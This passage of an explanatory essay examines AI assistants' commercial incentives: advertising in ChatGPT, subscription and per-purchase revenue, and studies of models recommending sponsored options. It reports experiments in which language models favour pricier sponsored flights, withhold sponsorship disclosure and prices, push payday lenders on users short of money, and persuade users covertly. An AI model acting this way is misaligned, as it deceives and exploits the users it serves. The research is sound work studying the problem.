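Alice foresaw that she would ask for fast food and decided in advance, with her health in mind, how the assistant should respond. If it gives in whenever she asks, her earlier instruction accomplishes nothing. But she is an adult who has to live with the decision, and since giving that instruction her health may have improved, or she may have come to think she was too strict. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether the assistant should follow her earlier instruction or her current request. They are still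 cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to weigh earlier and later wishes.

Whether a refusal is justified depends partly on how much it restricts Alice. An assistant that declines to place the order leaves her free to order the food herself, much as a friend might refuse to buy cigarettes for someone who is trying to quit. Blocking her payment card would need far stronger justification. Some requests should override the commitment. If Alice has diabetes and her blood sugar is dangerously low, she may need the sugary drink she told the assistant not to order.

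If Alice cancels her instruction, the cancellation could take effect after a waiting period, on the next day. The assistant would still refuse tonight's burger, the kind of request she wanted help resisting, but she could end the arrangement whenever she had a lasting change of mind. She should agree to this rule when she makes the commitment, so that the assistant does not invent it when she is hungry.

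The waiting period protects her against a passing craving but not against an assistant that has spent months telling her not to worry, because the resulting change of mind may last well beyond a day. Before treating the cancellation as her own decision, a reviewer would need to check what the assistant had told her about her health since she made the commitment. If the assistant had played down a risk, it should correct what it told her before letting her decide.

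## Assistants funded by advertising or engagement

A coaching assistant tries to change its user's habits because the user asked it to. When advertisers pay for an assistant, someone other than the user may gain from changing what the user wants. The user may welcome the change, since people are often glad to hear about a product. But anyone judging such an assistant also has to know who pays for it and what they pay for.

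### Who carries advertising in late 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. In August, it said its annualized advertising revenue was $1 billion. By October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*.

According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads may appear on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan, but not on the more expensive personal plans, on business or education accounts, or on accounts that OpenAI identifies as belonging to someone under 18. The ads are labeled and appear below the reply. OpenAI is also testing image ads that appear while ChatGPT generates a picture. It does not place ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics, and it does not accept political advertising.

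OpenAI chooses ads partly from the current conversation. If a user has turned on personalized ads, it can also use past chats, memory and earlier responses to ads. Users can turn personalized ads off, and OpenAI did not initially offer them in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Advertisers never see the chats and receive only totals, such as views and clicks.

OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, which it says it optimizes for what is most helpful to the user. The help page adds that ads run on separate systems from the chat model. An independent audit, cited in *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), supports the separation at least in placement. It found that ChatGPT shows its ads below the generated text and apart from it.

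Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) report in *Just Ask for a Table* that Google extended advertising to AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and in eleven more countries by December. Pouryousef and colleagues list Microsoft's advertising business for its Copilot assistant among ad networks. Stands, a software vendor, says in its guide *OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT* that Anthropic has kept Claude free of ads, but this is not a commitment from Anthropic.

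### What each source of revenue rewards

| Source of revenue | What raises it | How a change in users could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | People keep paying | They become easier to satisfy |
| Ads matched to an existing want | People ask about things they mean to buy | They turn to shopping more often |
| Payment per purchase | People buy | They start to want what the assistant can sell |

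A company that refuses advertising and charges a subscription still has a reason to change what its users want, because it earns more when they stay longer. If a plan costs $20 a month and 5 percent of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber makes 20 payments, for a total of $400. Cutting cancellations to 4 percent raises the total to $500. The company gains the same $100 per subscriber whether people stay because the answers improved or because they have come to expect less.

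An operator has less to gain from changing what users want when its ads match wants they already have. For example, a mattress company might pay for an ad below the answer when someone asks for help choosing a mattress. The user already wants a mattress, so the operator gains nothing in that conversation by creating the want. Over several months, the operator could still gain if users brought up shopping more often.

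An operator paid per purchase gets a share of the sale, no matter who first had the idea of buying. Features for buying from inside an assistant exist, and *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites two of them: Instant Checkout, which OpenAI announced in September 2025, and Perplexity's Instant Buy.

An ad business can move from the second kind of revenue toward the third. OpenAI says its ad system already selects ads based on "expected relevance and outcomes". According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*, advertisers will be able to send their own sales data to that system. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes a company plan for new "objectives" and "buying options". A system that learns which ads lead to sales could learn to create wants as well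 as find existing ones, because its sales records don't distinguish the two.

### Serving a want and producing one

Suppose an operator earns $10 whenever a user buys a tent. Of 1,000 users, 50 already want one, and 40 percent of those would buy one through the assistant anyway. Good advice raises that to 60 percent, which adds 10 sales and $100.

The other 950 users have no interest in tents. If enthusiastic talk about camping from the assistant makes 3 percent of them want one, and half of those people buy, it adds about 14 sales and $142. Creating the desire for a tent therefore earns more than selling to users who already had it, even at a 3 percent success rate.

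The two are worth the same when the share of other users who acquire the want equals

s × g ÷ ((1 − s) × p)

where *s* is the share of users who already have the want, *g* is the increase in their purchase rate from good advice, and *p* is the purchase rate among people who have just acquired it. In the example this comes to 0.05 × 0.2 ÷ (0.95 × 0.5), or about 2.1 percent. If half of all users already wanted a tent, it would be 40 percent. An operator paid by the sale therefore has the most to gain from producing wants for things that few people want yet.

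Trying to produce a want can also annoy users. If each attempt loses the operator more than 15 cents of future revenue on average, the extra $142 disappears. This gives subscription businesses, and other operators that users can easily leave, some reason not to try, but only if users notice the attempt and mind it.

Better measurement of advertising does not help with this. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI is piloting incrementality tests, which estimate how many sales would not have happened without the ads. Such a test would rightly exclude the 20 tents that people were going to buy anyway, but it would count the 10 sales that came from good advice the same way as the 14 that came from a new want.

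Some of those new campers may be delighted. When an assistant changes what its users want, the operator's profit is a reason to check whether they endorse the change, but it doesn't show whether they do.

### What keeping ads out of the answer leaves in place

If a system writes its answer before choosing an ad, the sponsor cannot directly influence the answer. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. The model writes an answer without ads, and an auction then places ready-made ads between its passages. Advertisers bid beforehand on broad categories, such as hotels or airlines, and never see the conversation. The operator can screen and label every ad in advance. The design also removes the risk that the model invents claims about a sponsor's product.

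The design does not stop the company from choosing a model by its revenue. Hotel ads suit replies that mention hotels. Suppose version A of the model mentions hotels in 20 percent of travel conversations and version B in 30 percent. If each mention earns five cents, A brings in $10 for every 1,000 travel conversations and B brings in $15. A company that keeps the version with the higher revenue will keep B, even though no advertiser changed an answer and no one trained B to sell. The same happens if it keeps the version with the longest sessions, because a longer conversation has room for more ads. Choosing between versions this way is the outer selection loop from the unit tests of Krueger and colleagues.

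OpenAI's stated principles address part of this. The company says that it does not optimize for time spent and that it puts user trust and user experience ahead of revenue. The first statement rules out session length as a goal. The second ranks revenue below other aims but does not exclude it from decisions about which model to release. Neither mentions retention. An outsider would need to see the company's criteria for releasing a model to know how much these promises restrict its decisions. The 2025 GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released partly because of user ratings and usage patterns, shows that such criteria can matter more than the training objective.

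Advertising can also reach ChatGPT's answers in two smaller ways. A user can share an ad with ChatGPT and ask about it, and ChatGPT may refer to that conversation in later chats if the user allows it to draw on chat history. OpenAI says that clicking or hiding an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory.

Advertising can also reach users through outside tools. Assistants increasingly search and shop by calling servers that other companies run, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 of these servers in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on 579, or 0.57 percent. Of the 6,499 ads they collected, only 9.3 percent were explicitly labeled as sponsored, and most of the links hid their destination. The assistant reads these results before it writes, so it can present a paid item to the user as ordinary advice. This is rare today,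 but an assistant maker's promises about advertising don't bind the companies that run the tools.

### Engagement and what people say they want

Social media companies had a version of this problem first. They ranked posts by predicted clicks, replies and shares, partly because they sell users' attention to advertisers. In 2025, Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues published an audit of Twitter that compared its engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked.

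The researchers also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced angry and partisan content, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. Stated preferences are therefore useful as a check on engagement, but a poor choice as the only target.

The evidence on assistants is thinner. Chen and colleagues, discussed earlier, found that what people said they valued in a reply did little to predict how they rated replies, but their participants saw no ads. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the commercial question by comparing the ad placement people prefer with the one they say they would click.

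The researchers took 258 conversations, each with one answer and one matching ad, and put the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared the versions in pairs on six questions, including which version they preferred overall and which ad they would click if they had to click one. They made these comparisons with and without a "Sponsored" label, giving 18,576 judgments in total. The researchers converted the judgments into scores that add up to 1 across the four positions, so a score of 0.25 means no particular preference.

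| Position of the ad | Overall preference, no label | Click likelihood, no label | Overall preference, labeled | Click likelihood, labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.199 | 0.252 | not among the highest |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.325 | 0.364 | 0.369 |

When the ad was unlabeled, people preferred it late in the answer but would be more likely to click it at the very end, so a company that optimized for clicks would give them a layout they liked less. Labeled ads did best at the end, where people both preferred them and would be most likely to click them. OpenAI puts labeled ads at the end of answers, and the result suggests that advertisers lose little from this. The clicks were hypothetical, and each judgment was about a single reply.

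Ai and colleagues also had eight leading language models make the same comparisons. Even the most consistent model reversed about a quarter of its decisions when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions. A company that used a language model instead of its users to decide where to place ads would often get the wrong answer.

### When the sponsor reaches the model

Several research teams have tested what happens without separation. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 language models the job of booking flights for a company that earns extra commission from certain airlines. The instructions suggested favoring those airlines but did not require it. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

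Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. The models recommended the sponsored option 64 percent of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49 percent of the time to those who seemed poor.

To see what drove the choice, Wu and colleagues told the models the customer's wealth and the commission rate, then fitted this formula:

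log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (c₁ − c₂) ÷ w + γ × r × c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the prices of the ordinary and sponsored flights, w is the customer's wealth, and r is the commission rate. The fitted parameters measure the model's general leaning toward the sponsor (α), its sensitivity to the customer's loss (β) and its sensitivity to the company's gain (γ). Most models leaned strongly toward the sponsor and responded to the customer's loss, but less consistently to the commission.

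Maier and colleagues repeated this test with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent changed the sponsored share by at most 7 points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. These models were only told about the commission in their instructions. Training a model to earn commission would reward it for responding to the commission.

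In another of Wu and colleagues' tests, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast every time. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops. When the models raised the alternative, they left out the price in an average of 21 percent of cases and did not disclose the sponsorship in 65 percent. When the sponsors were payday lenders and the user was short of money, GPT-5.1 recommended them 71 percent of the time.

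Operator instructions did not reliably stop models from favoring the sponsored flight. When told to act only in the customer's interest, many models recommended it less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90 percent of the time. Because models differ this much, a company that changes its model has to run the test again.

### Asking for a table

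Maier and colleagues repeated the flight experiment on ten open models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with 100 trials per model. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time and the OpenAI models 53.0 percent. These figures depend on which language model classifies the replies. For the open models, two other classifiers gave rates of 65 and 71 percent for the same replies.

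The researchers then added a sentence of no more than thirty tokens, the word fragments that language models read, to the customer's message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0 percent for the open models and to zero for the other two. This result barely changed with the classifier. Asking the assistant to ignore any instruction to favor sponsors worked almost as well, lowering the rate to 3.7 percent for the open models. Asking it to act as an independent travel adviser left the rate at 20.1 percent.

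The sentence requests a table and tells the model to decide by price. Someone choosing a therapist or a school could not state the criterion so simply. This request also works only for a person who already knows what they are shopping for. A table of tents shows which one is cheapest, but it doesn't help someone who didn't want a tent until the assistant suggested one.

The researchers also did not see it as an answer to harmful products. Both OpenAI models mentioned a payday lender to a user in financial distress in all 100 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted mentions by searching for names and phrases. This method could also count warnings against such loans, but a check of 30 replies suggested that this inflated the figures by less than 2 percent.

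### What happens to the people

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book from a real catalog to receive after the study. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books to be sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better suited to participants than the others.

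| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that displayed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

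Chance alone would give 20 percent in the first column. The accuracy figures count people who noticed no bias as zero. Showing sponsored books first made little difference on the search page or in the chatbot. The large rise came only when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. The labels lowered the share by 5.7 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

Participants who used a chatbot enjoyed the task more than those who used the search page, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. A company that compared the two by satisfaction would choose the chatbot without learning whether people got better books.

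Salvi and colleagues also offered each participant a dollar instead of the book. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and hardly at all in the search group. Most people who had kept a book still kept it, which is some evidence that they did not feel cheated, though a dollar is a weak test of how much anyone wanted the book.

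*Ads that Talk Back* (Tang and colleagues, 2024) examines ads woven into a chatbot's replies and tailored to the user. It reports that serving ads lowered the model's scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2 percent, so ordinary quality tests would hardly detect the ads. Pouryousef and colleagues cite the study as finding that users often fail to recognize ads in chatbot answers, even when the answer carries a disclosure. Together with Salvi and colleagues' results, this makes it less likely that users will punish an operator for selling to them, which was the main restraint in the tent example.

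None of these experiments measures a lasting change in taste. Two teams recorded what models recommend, and the others recorded reactions or a choice within one session. A reader who wants a thriller can choose the sponsored one without any change in taste. To detect such a change, the researchers would have had to test participants again weeks later, without the chatbot. Shi and colleagues' 28-day ChatGPT trial came closest, but it studied whom people wanted to confide in and did not involve advertising.

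### The rules on advertising and manipulation

American law focuses on deception. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices. Under a 2015 Commission policy, which Xu and colleagues quote, an ad that people cannot identify as an ad is deceptive if it leads them to think it is independent or impartial. Wu and colleagues point to a similar rule for rankings that look objective but depend on payment. A deployed assistant that concealed sponsorship as often as the models in their experiment could well be breaking the law.

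European Union law regulates both ad labelling and manipulative AI. Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label ads and tell users who is behind each ad and why they are seeing it. Lawmakers wrote this rule with websites and social networks in mind, so how far it covers private chats is debatable. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans AI systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to the same effect.

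An assistant that steered people in debt toward payday loans might fall under that last ban. One that gradually gave its users a taste for camping, with every ad properly labeled, would probably break none of these rules, because it would not deceive users about who is paying, and buying camping gear is not a significant harm. The law mostly leaves the operator to judge whether users would endorse the change.

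### The case for advertising

The best argument for ads is that they pay for people who would otherwise get a worse assistant or none. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* cites estimates from early 2025 that only about 5 percent of ChatGPT's users were paying. According to the same article, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned of a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy. OpenAI now argues that ads keep the free service fast and reliable for hundreds of millions of people. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and features.

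Ads can also be useful to users. Someone planning a dinner for twelve may be glad to learn of a grocery delivery service. In the tent example, the ten extra sales went to people who wanted a tent and got help finding one, which they wouldn't have gotten from an assistant that never mentioned products.

In April 2025, Xu and colleagues asked 48 people about ads in chatbot replies, and 65 percent called them unacceptable while 4 percent called them acceptable. The sample was tiny, and no one had yet seen OpenAI's ads. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed them, but it gave no figures. Ads that changed what some people want would produce the same results, because those people would trust the assistant and welcome the offers.

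An operator could find out with a randomized trial like the one in the section on measurement, withholding ads from some users for several months. Comparing users who see ads with users who have turned them off would not work, because the two groups differ from the start. An operator paid by the sale could also take a commission only when the user mentioned wanting the product first. In the tent example, it would still earn $100 for good advice, but nothing directly from the 14 sales to people it had talked into camping.
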